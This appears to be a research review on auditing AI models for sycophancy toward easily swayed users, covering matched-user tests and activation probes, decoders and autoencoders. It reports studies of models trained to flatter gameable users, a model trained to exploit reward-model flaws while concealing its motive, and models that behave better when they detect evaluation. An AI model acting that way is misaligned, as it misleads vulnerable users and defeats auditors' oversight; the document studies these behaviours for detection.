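so the 40-point gap is more than 7 standard errors. The test is so much more sensitive because gameable users make up half the sample instead of 2%. It measures how differently the assistant treats them, and gives no information about how common they are.

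The auditor needs more users to detect a smaller gap. With 100 users of each kind, she has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 17%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, she would need about 430 of each, and for a rise from 5% to 7%, about 2,200.

### Writing the requests and the users

The auditor first chooses requests that an assistant could answer with either flattery or candour, such as questions about business plans, family quarrels or health decisions, rather than unit conversions. The requests should resemble those the product's users make. The model should also have the product's instructions, since Eshuijs and colleagues found that telling models they were therapists changed which ones exploited users most.

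Matched users are hard to write. The two café owners from the start of this report would make a poor test because she has compared three leases and he may not have looked at any, so an honest adviser could reasonably answer them differently. In a matched pair, both users have compared three leases, and both mention their friends' doubts because those doubts are evidence about the plan. Only one adds that he trusts the assistant more than he trusts his friends.

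*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) follows the same rule. Each of its 11 personas has three altered copies, one with a different location, one with a different age and one with a different gender. Everything else, including race, education and political leaning, stays fixed.

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change the reply, so the test also needs control users who differ from the basic user in an irrelevant trait. An auditor can deliver both kinds of trait in several ways:

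| Delivery | Susceptible user | Control user |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trait | Trusts the assistant more than his friends | Prefers trains to buses |
| Writing style | Writes as though the plan were obviously right | Writes without capital letters |
| Conversation history | Thanked the assistant warmly whenever it agreed with him | Thanked it warmly for recipes |
| Saved memory | "Finds disagreement upsetting" | "Finds early mornings difficult" |

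Several controls are better than one. With 20 irrelevant traits as controls, for example, the susceptibility cue has only a 1 in 21 chance of producing the largest change in the replies by luck. A large effect from a control also deserves a closer look, because Williams and colleagues showed that training can tie targeting to something as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

A test's result can depend on whether the model receives a summary of the user or the user's past conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, then gave this context to five models along with other people's requests for personal advice. A memory profile summarising the user increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either the profile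 or the conversations. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given the conversations but did not change significantly with the profile, so a test that used only memory profiles would have missed the effect.

Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations that involved no real user. Tests that use a conversation history therefore need a control history of similar length and tone.

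### Sampling, scoring and comparing

Language models can give different replies to the same prompt, so the auditor has to sample many. New requests are usually worth more than further replies to the same ones, because the gap between users may be large for one request and absent for another. If the true gap varies between requests with standard deviation τ, and the test uses *R* requests with *k* replies per kind of user, then

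standard error² = τ²/R + σ²/(Rk)

where σ² is the random variation that remains within each request. Suppose τ is 20 points in the earlier example. With 100 requests and one reply each, the 40-point gap is still more than 7 standard errors. With five requests and 20 replies each, it falls to about 4, although the number of replies is the same.

The auditor should then remove any passage in which a reply repeats the cue. Next, a judge, who may be a person or another model, scores each reply for framing and for harm without seeing which user received it. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-point scale that could serve here. A score of 1 is a pass, 2 is a fault that can be fixed by repairing one clause, 3 is a fault that changes what the reply does, and 4 is a fault that is central to the reply or persists through the conversation.

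Finally, the auditor subtracts the basic user's score from the susceptible user's for each request, averages the differences, and compares the result with the same average for the controls. If she tests many cues, she must correct for the number of comparisons, since about one in 20 will look significant by chance at the usual threshold.

### What comparisons between users have found

Models change their replies to fit a description of the user when the description suits the request. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested this with 3,298 messages, each designed to draw inappropriate agreement from a model talking to a specific synthetic persona. Fourteen models answered every message under 13 conditions. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the intended persona raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 7.4). Adding the profile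 of a very different person raised it by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. The matching profile raised the rate for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

This is strong evidence that information about a user affects whether models agree with them. It is weaker evidence that models agree more with people who are easily swayed, because a matching profile may also make the message more believable. A more direct analysis had two language models score each profile for how strongly it suggested that the user wanted agreement. Giving the tested models the profile increased agreement slightly more for personas with higher scores. But when the tested models had the profile, those personas received no more agreement than the rest (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.98 to 1.02). The personas also differed in many other ways, so this is far from a matched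 test. An auditor could create one by changing a single sentence in each profile.

Inappropriate agreement varied much more with how open to disagreement the user seemed in the message itself. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Some of this gap may come from differences in the claims the messages made, or from the scoring, since the grader considered the user's openness when judging whether agreement was appropriate.

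In the conditions with a conversation history, a long conversation about mathematics and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. The intended persona's own past conversations raised it by 1.7 points, and a different persona's raised it by 2.2. An auditor who used only the technical conversation as a control would have mistaken the effect of personal chat for a response to the particular user.

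How a user writes seems to have little influence on which persuasive techniques a model uses. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and users with 15 styles of response, such as venting, arguing, correcting the model and telling anecdotes. The opening questions came from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. When nobody had told the models to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 turns contained at least one technique from a standard list, most often an appeal to logic. The mix of techniques varied considerably between topics and between models, but was largely the same for every style of user. There were some exceptions. For example, models complimented users 16.4 percentage points more often when users shared anecdotes.

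This is some evidence against the idea that today's models adjust their framing finely to each user. But Poungpeth and colleagues did not design the styles to signal susceptibility, and someone who argues may be as easy to flatter as someone who vents. The list is also so broad that nearly every turn counted as persuasive, so the overall rate had no room to rise. An auditor borrowing the design would do better to score whether the reply left out or played down an important fact, and to compare users within a topic, because encouragement appeared in 53.1% of turns about mental health and 19.6% of turns overall.

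The most careful design to borrow is from a study of user awareness by Zhong and colleagues, published by the research organisation Transluce. The researchers gave Claude the same tasks under 280 identities, which appeared in an email address, a folder name and a memory file. A quarter of the identities were well-known people in AI. Each had a "twin" with the same employer but an invented name, to separate the effect of being recognised from the effect of working at a company such as Anthropic. Celebrities from outside AI controlled for fame, and invented members of the public provided the baseline.

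When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would. The twins produced a smaller shift in the same direction. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5.0 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary identities. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The group average hid most of the effect on her, just as an overall rate of harm hides the targeting of particular users.

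Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed this, since a judge model found that it explicitly mentioned who the user was in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. Recognising a famous researcher is a different ability from estimating how easily someone is swayed. The effects in this study were also mostly harmless.

### How the test can mislead

If a language model writes the susceptible users, they may reveal their wishes more plainly than real people do, and the test will then overstate how differently the assistant treats them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike in style, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of complaining. Real people scored 92.7 out of 100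 on an index of realism, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. When a test's cue is in the writing style, both users should therefore write in the same dialect, or the auditor may mistake a response to dialect for a response to susceptibility. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) warns that personas built from demographic labels can become caricatures, and advises auditing the personas themselves.

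People who know easily swayed users can write better profiles of them. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues asked professionals in health and finance to describe clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. With users' permission, an auditor could also start from real conversations and change only the sentence that suggests how easily the user is swayed.

A reply can acknowledge that someone is frightened and still tell him his plan is bad. If the susceptible users sound more emotional, a kind assistant will be warmer to them, and a careless judge will score that warmth as sycophancy. People make a similar association. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for rating chatbots, found that higher sycophancy scores went with higher empathy ratings.

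Pulipaka and colleagues score sycophancy separately from *calibrated validation*. Suppose a team leader is angry about a missed deadline and believes that a colleague caused it on purpose. Under their rules, an assistant should acknowledge the anger and say that the missed deadline alone doesn't prove intent. Agreeing that the colleague did it on purpose fails on sycophancy, and ignoring the anger fails on calibrated validation. The eight models they tested tended to give in over ten-turn conversations, or to become cold when told to put accuracy first. With only a sycophancy score, that coldness would have looked like an improvement.

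A model that detects signs of an evaluation may behave well with everyone, which would hide a real gap in how it treats different users. The susceptibility cue may be one such sign, since few real users announce that they are gullible. When Zhong and colleagues stated outright that a user tested AI models for misaligned behaviour, references to being evaluated appeared in Claude's reasoning in up to 48% of replies, depending on the user's identity. In their main experiment, where the user's identity was only part of the background, the rate was 1.5%.

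An auditor can reduce this risk by delivering the cue through history or style and by choosing equally odd controls. Checking the model's reasoning for mentions of evaluation is less useful than it used to be. In the comparison of 24 models, an older Claude model mentioned evaluation in 7.7% of traces and an older GLM model in 31%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, yet their behaviour still changed with the user.

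Answering two users differently is sometimes justified because it protects one of them. Kempermann and colleagues had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judging model rated the advice 5 out of 7 ("safe") when given no information about the user, but rated the same advice 3 out of 7 ("somewhat unsafe") when told that the user was highly vulnerable. They did not check these ratings against human experts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, advice that suits most people could plausibly harm someone with heavy debts and nobody to turn to.

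Treating everyone identically is therefore the wrong standard, and a judge who cannot see the user will miss some harm. One solution is to have two judges score each reply. The first, who cannot see the user's profile, records how the reply is framed and whether it includes the important facts. The second then reads the profile and decides whether the reply served that person's interests.

Assistants may also apply weaker safeguards to more susceptible users. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that personalised agents complied with harmful requests more often when they had memories of the user and the request sounded like that user. Emotionally sensitive or dependent users were the most exposed, and a user whose conversations were mostly about daily routine was the least. The requests differed from user to user, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dependence,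 but auditors still have good reason to include requests that the assistant should refuse.

### From replies to a hidden user model

An auditor who finds a gap can use the assistant's behaviour to narrow down what its model of the user contains. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed a method for recovering the information a personalised agent has about a user. The method makes ordinary requests and examines the choices they leave open. For example, if the agent suggests only vegetarian restaurants when the request didn't mention diet, the method generates the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian. It repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then tests the hypothesis on another task, such as checking whether the agent also chooses a vegetarian menu when arranging catering.

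With at most 16 follow-up requests, the method reached an F1 score of 0.619 for recovering facts about the user, compared with 0.100 for the best existing attack. Choosing each request based on earlier answers more than doubled the score, from 0.281 for a fixed series of about the same length to 0.651. The method also worked on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, where it averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best rival.

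The same procedure could test whether an assistant assumes the café owner wants validation. If it praises his plan, the auditor rewords the request, then has him submit a cover letter and a holiday itinerary. If the assistant praises all three and doesn't do so for matched users, its praise more likely comes from an assumption about him than from a favourable view of café plans.

Li and colleagues found that a method can predict an agent's choices well without identifying what caused them. On Amazon's service, a rival method predicted the agent's choices almost as well as theirs did, but was far worse at recovering the fact behind them. They could tell the difference only because they knew what the service had stored, which an auditor of an ordinary assistant does not know.

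A theorem about human users shows how complete this kind of ambiguity can be. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who chooses repeatedly between slot machines and learns from the results. Let μ be a machine's true chance of paying out, *u* the chance that the player registers a win as a win, and *v* the chance that she mistakes a loss for one. The machine then seems to her to pay out with probability

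ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a player chooses between two machines that pay out 80% and 40% of the time. She overlooks a quarter of her wins but never mistakes a loss for a win, so the machines seem to her to pay out 60% and 30% of the time. Her choices will follow the same pattern as those of a player who notices every win on machines that really do pay out at those rates. Someone who sees only the choices can only guess which player is which, however long they watch.

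Intervening can help, depending on the bias. If a player discounts evidence against what she already believes, a run of forced losses will expose the bias, because she will keep playing a machine that an unbiased player would abandon. Forced losses won't expose a tendency to overlook wins, because a player with that bias still sees losses accurately.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to assistants, but auditors face a similar problem. An assistant might flatter the café owner because it estimates that he wants validation, because it estimates that he is upset, or because training has linked phrases about trust to warm replies. A matched-user test can distinguish these explanations only if it includes prompts for which they predict different replies. If two explanations predict the same reply to every prompt the auditor tries, she has to examine the model's activations to tell them apart.

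## Reading what a model believes about its user

Here, a model's "belief" about its user is an estimate that affects the model's answers, and the word does not imply a mind. Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot model from Meta, computes 5,120 numbers at each of its 40 layers for every *token* (a word or part of a word), or about 20 million for a 100-token message. Any estimate the model has made of its user is somewhere among these numbers. Researchers can look for it with a probe that returns a label, a decoder that answers questions, or an autoencoder that writes an open-ended description.

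### Probes and the dashboard

Most later work on the subject builds on Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had language models play users of a given age, gender, education level and socioeconomic status. They ran the conversations through Llama-2-Chat-13B, recorded its activations, and trained linear probes on them. For an attribute with two values, such a probe calculates

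P(value | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. The weights define a direction in the activations, so researchers can also try steering along it.

To read an attribute, the dashboard's designers added a prompt asking the model about the user and applied the probe to the resulting activations. These probes were 94% to 98% accurate, though *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that classifiers using only the wording of the conversations did about as well. Viegas (2024), one of the designers, raised the same difficulty in a talk. Given the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts the user is wealthy, but it may only be detecting that the words are associated with wealth.

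The dashboard displayed the four estimates beside the chat and updated them during the conversation. A user who disagreed with an estimate could change it, and the system would steer the model's activations to match. With socioeconomic status set low, for example, the chatbot might leave expensive flights out of its travel advice. The nineteen people who tried the system liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers, and felt more in control of the conversation because they could change them.

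A similar display could show the café owner that the assistant predicts he will want agreement, and let him correct that prediction. The study is too small to show how many people would use the control, and someone who enjoys flattery might not use it.

The 2025 follow-up by Chen and colleagues found user models in several open chatbots, so the result does not depend on Llama-2, which is now an old model. The follow-up covered the same four attributes and also used *causal mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a cue's effect on the reply passes through an internal state. The results suggested that the user model helps determine the reply, and steering the user model changed both the style and the content of the chatbot's replies.

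### Small edits that change the estimate

A probe can also reveal which features of a message a model's estimate depends on. In August 2026 a researcher posted an experiment that applied probes of this kind to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. It used 48 neutral messages on subjects such as travel, cooking and health, and 520 pairs of messages that differed in a single feature. Some of the edits changed the most likely value of an attribute:

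| Edit | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Adding one emoji | Gender switched in 15% of messages, always from male to female; socioeconomic status switched in 25% |
| Adding a luxury term such as "five-star" | Socioeconomic status switched in 6 of 10 pairs |
| Adding a budget term such as "cheapest" | Socioeconomic status switched in 1 of 16 pairs |
| Removing capitals or punctuation | Education switched downwards in 7% of pairs |
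| Using more complex grammar | Education tended to rise |
| Using British spelling or writing contractions in full | Almost no effect |

Three larger open models, including one from Google and one from the research institute Ai2, responded similarly to the edits. Their results across the combinations of edit and attribute had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the first model's.

Some individual readings look absurd. The probe gave "As a mum of three" a 50% chance of coming from a man. The explanation is that the estimate starts from a strong default, since a neutral message already had a 94% chance of being male. Log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), make the effect of the phrase easier to see:

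| Message | Probability of male | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 5.5 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0.50 | 0 |

The two phrases moved the estimate by the same amount in opposite directions. An auditor should therefore compare a probe's reading for a user's message with its reading for a neutral one, such as a question about train times. If the probe gives a 70% chance that the user wants validation in both cases, the auditor has learned little about that user.

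In one example from the experiment, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji changed the model's estimate of the user's gender from 88% male to 90% female, and the reply became more reassuring and included more about anxiety. When the researcher kept the emoji but steered the estimate back to male, the extra reassurance disappeared. This is a single conversation, but it illustrates a problem for matched-user tests. If an auditor uses emojis to make a user sound needy, the assistant may instead respond to its estimate of the user's gender.

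In separate tests, the probe for the user's mood only partly distinguished the user's own emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation. A probe for susceptibility could have the same weakness, and might wrongly flag a user who isn't easily swayed but has pasted in a friend's plea for reassurance.

### Decoders that answer questions

Probes need labelled examples for every attribute. Labels that describe the real user can also teach a probe to predict who the user is instead of what the assistant believes. If an assistant mistakes a woman for a man, a probe trained on her real gender learns to output "woman", although the assistant will answer her as if she were a man.

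Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce tried to solve both problems in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They define a *revealed belief* as what a model's answers to ordinary questions imply about the user. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, the revealed belief is that they live in Japan. Holmov and colleagues also avoid outside labels, by training on the model's own beliefs about its users.

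Choi and colleagues created examples for 80 categories of user attribute, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Each example had a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation) that revealed the attribute, and a question whose answer depended on it. In one, the system prompt stated that the user exercised a few times a month, and the user asked how many calories to eat.

The model answered each question twice. GPT-4.1-mini then judged which value of the attribute each answer assumed, choosing from a list that they presented in several random orders. Averaging its probabilities gave p(a), the strength of the revealed belief in value *a*. They kept an example only if the intended value had the highest probability and

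p(a) > p₀(a) + 0.01

where p₀(a) is the corresponding probability without any information about the user. This condition matters because models have defaults for other attributes besides gender, such as assuming that a user lives in the United States.

For Llama-3.1-70B, 109,514 of 421,632 examples (26%) passed, compared with 20% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Some of the rejected examples were badly written, but the low rates also suggest that telling a model something about a user doesn't guarantee that its answer will reflect it.

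The decoder is a copy of the model under study. Choi and colleagues inserted activations into it in place of words, added a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and trained it to give the answer matching the revealed belief. They took the activations only from the user's question, so the decoder could not read the attribute directly from the system prompt. Because the decoder answers in ordinary language, an auditor can ask it about attributes not in its training, and it often answered these questions well.

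#### Compared with asking the model directly

The simplest alternative is to ask the assistant what it believes about the user. Choi and colleagues compared the approaches on PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true gender did.

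Questioning the larger model revealed much less. An open question produced the right gender 26% of the time and a multiple-choice question 6%. The model's decoder reached 47%, which is still poor for an attribute with two common values. The two models' figures are not directly comparable, because Choi and colleagues filtered the smaller model's conversations for consistent beliefs but could not do so for the larger one.

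Asking the model directly often worked well for less sensitive attributes. It identified people's country, occupation and religion from short self-descriptions better than decoders that had not been trained on those attributes. A decoder is therefore most useful when a model is unlikely to answer, and an assistant may well avoid telling users that they are easily flattered.

Choi and colleagues had difficulty finding a question that would reveal a model's belief about the user without influencing it. When they asked the smaller model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Requests for a Wikipedia infobox or an obituary worked better, but only for gender and only in the smaller model. To reveal an assumption about susceptibility, an auditor might ask the assistant to draft advice for a colleague who has to give this user bad news. The request would need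 careful wording, since it could suggest that the user will take the news badly.

#### Checking that the decoder tracks the model

Choi and colleagues tested whether the decoder's readings followed changes inside the model. Using a separate method, they found sets of 8 to 26 neurons that influenced the model's belief that a user came from France, India or South Korea. Strengthening those neurons changed the model's answers, and the decoder's readings changed with them, even though the decoder's training included no such interventions.

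A decoder that received activations from one middle layer read the model's beliefs about as well as one that received activations from all the layers, but only the second could reliably steer the model's behaviour. An auditor who wants to both read beliefs and steer behaviour therefore needs activations from more than one layer.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) made training such assistants more general by rewarding them for accurately predicting a model's behaviour. The decoder has to pass the activations through a small set of active concepts before it answers, so an auditor can inspect those concepts as well as the answer.

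### Descriptions without questions

An auditor can only ask a decoder about beliefs she has already thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed by Anthropic researchers that doesn't need a question. The method trains two copies of the model together. The *verbaliser* receives an activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

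The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions lose a fair amount of the information in the activations.

A description can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than a hidden code, carries the information.

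#### What the descriptions revealed about users

The descriptions could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it. During Anthropic's pre-release testing, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a message written entirely in English. In one of these conversations, the descriptions repeatedly identified the user's real first language as Russian, even before the message mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from replying in Russian.

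The same thing happened in transcripts that switched to four other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. Training on these examples had apparently taught the model to look for signs of a user's "real" language.

This is the best precedent for the audit described here because it links a strange behaviour to a belief about the user, and then to a likely cause in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt they would have thought to ask a decoder the right question.

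They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. Its training included invented documents about 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to act on most of them and to conceal its reasons. AI agents auditing it with the descriptions could identify its motive without seeing its training data. In a typical success, the agent obtained a recipe with unnecessary chocolate and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

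So the method can expose a model's knowledge of what wins approval. That knowledge was about a reward model that supposedly rewarded the same things in every conversation, whereas a susceptibility model distinguishes between users. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but did not connect them to reward models.

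#### How far to trust the text

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. False statements were about equally common throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative overall.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting true claims usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

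A person can verify the claims in these checks because they are about text the model had read, but nobody can verify a claim like "the model thinks this user wants validation" in the same way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer from traces of a sad message that the user wants comfort, even if the model under study had not.

An auditor can test a description of a model's activations by editing it. In one experiment, the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering in a random direction. This supports the original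 description, although the effect was sensitive to small changes in the set-up.

The computing required limits how much of a conversation an auditor can examine. The main stage of training for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce 5 million tokens. In their tests of Claude's awareness of being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. On one test, the sampled descriptions revealed this awareness less often than Claude's written reasoning did, probably because the sample usually missed the relevant passage. Sampling could also miss a brief judgement about a user.

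Despite these limits, Anthropic's interpretability team expects methods that inspect activations to become more necessary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

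### Which methods could find susceptibility

The methods need different things from an auditor and can fail in different ways:

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Unexpected beliefs | Risk of wrong or invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | A conversation with it | Very low | Possible with open questions | It may refuse, guess or make a new inference |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples for each attribute | Low | None | It cannot invent text, but may detect wording alone |
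| Question-answering decoder | Activations, a trainable copy of the model and many examples | Moderate | Some, if the auditor asks about them | The question may suggest the answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and two trainable copies | High | Good | Details are often false |

Every method except asking the model directly requires access to its activations. Outsiders can get this access for open models, and Transluce and Anthropic have both released tools for some of those models. For a closed assistant, the developer has to run the tests or give someone else access.

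Any of these methods could in principle reveal an estimate of how easily a user is swayed, but none of the studies above reports finding one. Choi and colleagues mention the danger of an assistant inferring that a user is paranoid and reinforcing his fears, but their results are for attributes such as gender, religion and occupation. The closest result is still that of Cheng and colleagues, whose probes predicted how strongly a model would state that a user was seeking validation.

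A sensible search starts with open-ended descriptions of the assistant's activations in conversations with matched users. If the descriptions for the café owner repeatedly mention a wish for approval, and those for his matched counterpart don't, the auditor has a hypothesis that her own questions didn't suggest. She can then test it by asking a decoder the same question about many pairs of users. Suppose the decoder answers "yes" to "Does the model think this user wants agreement?" for 70% of the susceptible users and 65% of the controls. Most of those answers probably come from the question itself or from a default belief about users. Even the five-point gap is weak evidence if it depends on one wording, since rewording the questions changed scores by up to ten points for decoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained.

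Both methods take too much compute to run on every message a large service receives. A linear probe is light enough to run on all of them, but the auditor first has to decide which conversations should count as examples of a susceptible user.

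## Building a probe for susceptibility and judging its score

Susceptibility is harder to label than age or gender, because people can't reliably report it and it may change with the topic. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples it is trained on, so its score means little unless the auditor knows what the label measures. The auditor can label users by traits written into the prompt, by the feedback they gave, by measured changes in their beliefs, or by g(u), the extra approval a user gives one framing over another.

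### Choosing the label

The easiest way to label users is to write their traits into the text. The experimenter decides who is gullible and so knows every correct label, but the text also gives the label away, so a probe can score well by detecting phrases about trust and dependence. These labels also reflect how a person is described rather than how they react, and someone described as gullible may still dislike flattery.

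Labels based on writing style have a similar weakness. For action advice, Eshuijs and colleagues took the 5% of messages that sounded most validation-seeking and had a language model rewrite them to sound even more so. A probe trained on these messages might learn to detect the rewriting instead of validation-seeking. An auditor can reduce this risk by having the same model rewrite the comparison messages too.

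Feedback comes from the users themselves, but it also depends on the quality of the reply and on how freely each user gives approval. Suppose one man approves of 90% of replies, whether candid or flattering, while another approves of 10% of candid replies and 50% of flattering ones. A label based on total approval picks out the first man, whose g(u) is zero, and misses the second, whose g(u) is 0.4.

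Belief change is closest to the everyday meaning of "easily swayed". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour after they talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. But a label based on belief change also counts people who changed their minds because of a good argument, and people who started out undecided have more room to change. It misses the café owner, who already believes in his café, so flattery can win his approval without changing his beliefs.

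The difference in feedback, g(u), is the best label for this audit because it measures what training on feedback rewards. It can still be misleading if the flattering replies are also longer or better written, so the two framings should have the same facts and length. It also counts harmless preferences, so the auditor still has to judge harm separately.

The main practical problem is noise. Suppose each user gives a thumbs up or down to ten flattering replies and ten candid ones, and approves of about half. The standard error of that user's estimated g(u) is

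√(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) = 0.22

If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.2 across users, even a perfect probe could explain only 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.05), or 44%, of the variation in the labels, because the rest is noise. With 100 ratings of each framing, it could explain 89%, but few people will rate 200 replies.

Simulated users don't tire, so an auditor can have each one rate both framings hundreds of times. This gives a precise estimate of g(u), but the estimate describes the simulator rather than real people. For real people, estimating g(u) for groups of similar users gives less noisy labels but hides differences within each group.

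### What existing probes have measured

No one appears to have published a probe for gameability in an assistant trained on user feedback, though companies may have built some privately. Researchers have probed for demographic attributes, whether a user means harm, and the assumption that a user wants validation.

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to detect whether a persuasion attempt had succeeded, what personality the listener had, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each class. They tested the probes mainly on conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity.

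The success probe worked best in the middle of these conversations, around the turns where people usually said whether they would donate. It did worse during the small talk at the start and the goodbyes. In one conversation, its estimate fell sharply when the listener refused, then rose at "Have a nice day!" The probe seems mostly to detect that someone has agreed or sounds agreeable, whereas a susceptibility probe would have to predict the reaction before it happens.

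The personality probes are closer to that goal, but no method was consistently best at predicting the traits. The probes were better at finding resistance than susceptibility. Low agreeableness or high neuroticism scores in turns three to five identified many of the people who went on to refuse, with few false alarms, but high agreeableness and low neuroticism scores did not identify donors well. Even the resistance result needs caution, because GPT-4.1 wrote some of the unsuccessful conversations in the test set and the probes may have responded partly to its style.

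Jaipersaud and colleagues also found that conversations with extraverted listeners tended to contain more emotional appeals. This looks like the start of a persuasion profile, but that analysis can't show which appeals fail on which people, because all its charity conversations ended in a donation.

Llama read conversations that people or other models had written. It was not the persuader, and nobody had trained it to win these listeners' approval. The results show that a small model's activations contain information about persuasion in a text it reads, but not whether an assistant estimates its own user's susceptibility before choosing a reply.

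### Starting where the answer is known

An auditor should first try her method on models that researchers have trained to target gameable users. Williams et al. and Eshuijs et al. both published their code, and Eshuijs et al. used only 600 prompts per training run, so repeating their runs takes little compute. These models treat gameable users differently, so their activations must encode the distinction. If a probe can't find it there, a low score on a commercial assistant isn't evidence that the assistant lacks it.

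A high score is less informative because the cue is in the text, and the probe may only be detecting that cue. An auditor could address this by training a new model with two unrelated cues. Half of the gameable users would have notes saying they depend on the chatbot, and the other half would have notes saying their favourite colour is red. The auditor would fit a probe only on users with notes about dependence, then test it on users with notes about colour.

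Before feedback training, the probe should score no better than chance on the colours, since "red" has nothing to do with dependence. If it scores better afterwards, training has linked both cues to a shared internal state. Wording can't explain the improvement, because the probe's own training data contained no colours.

That shared state might still be a plan for the reply rather than an estimate of the user, since a model about to encourage someone may already represent encouragement in its activations. The auditor can check this by adding the same notes to requests that leave no room for flattery, such as converting miles to kilometres. If the probe still separates the two groups on these requests, it is more likely to be detecting something about the user.

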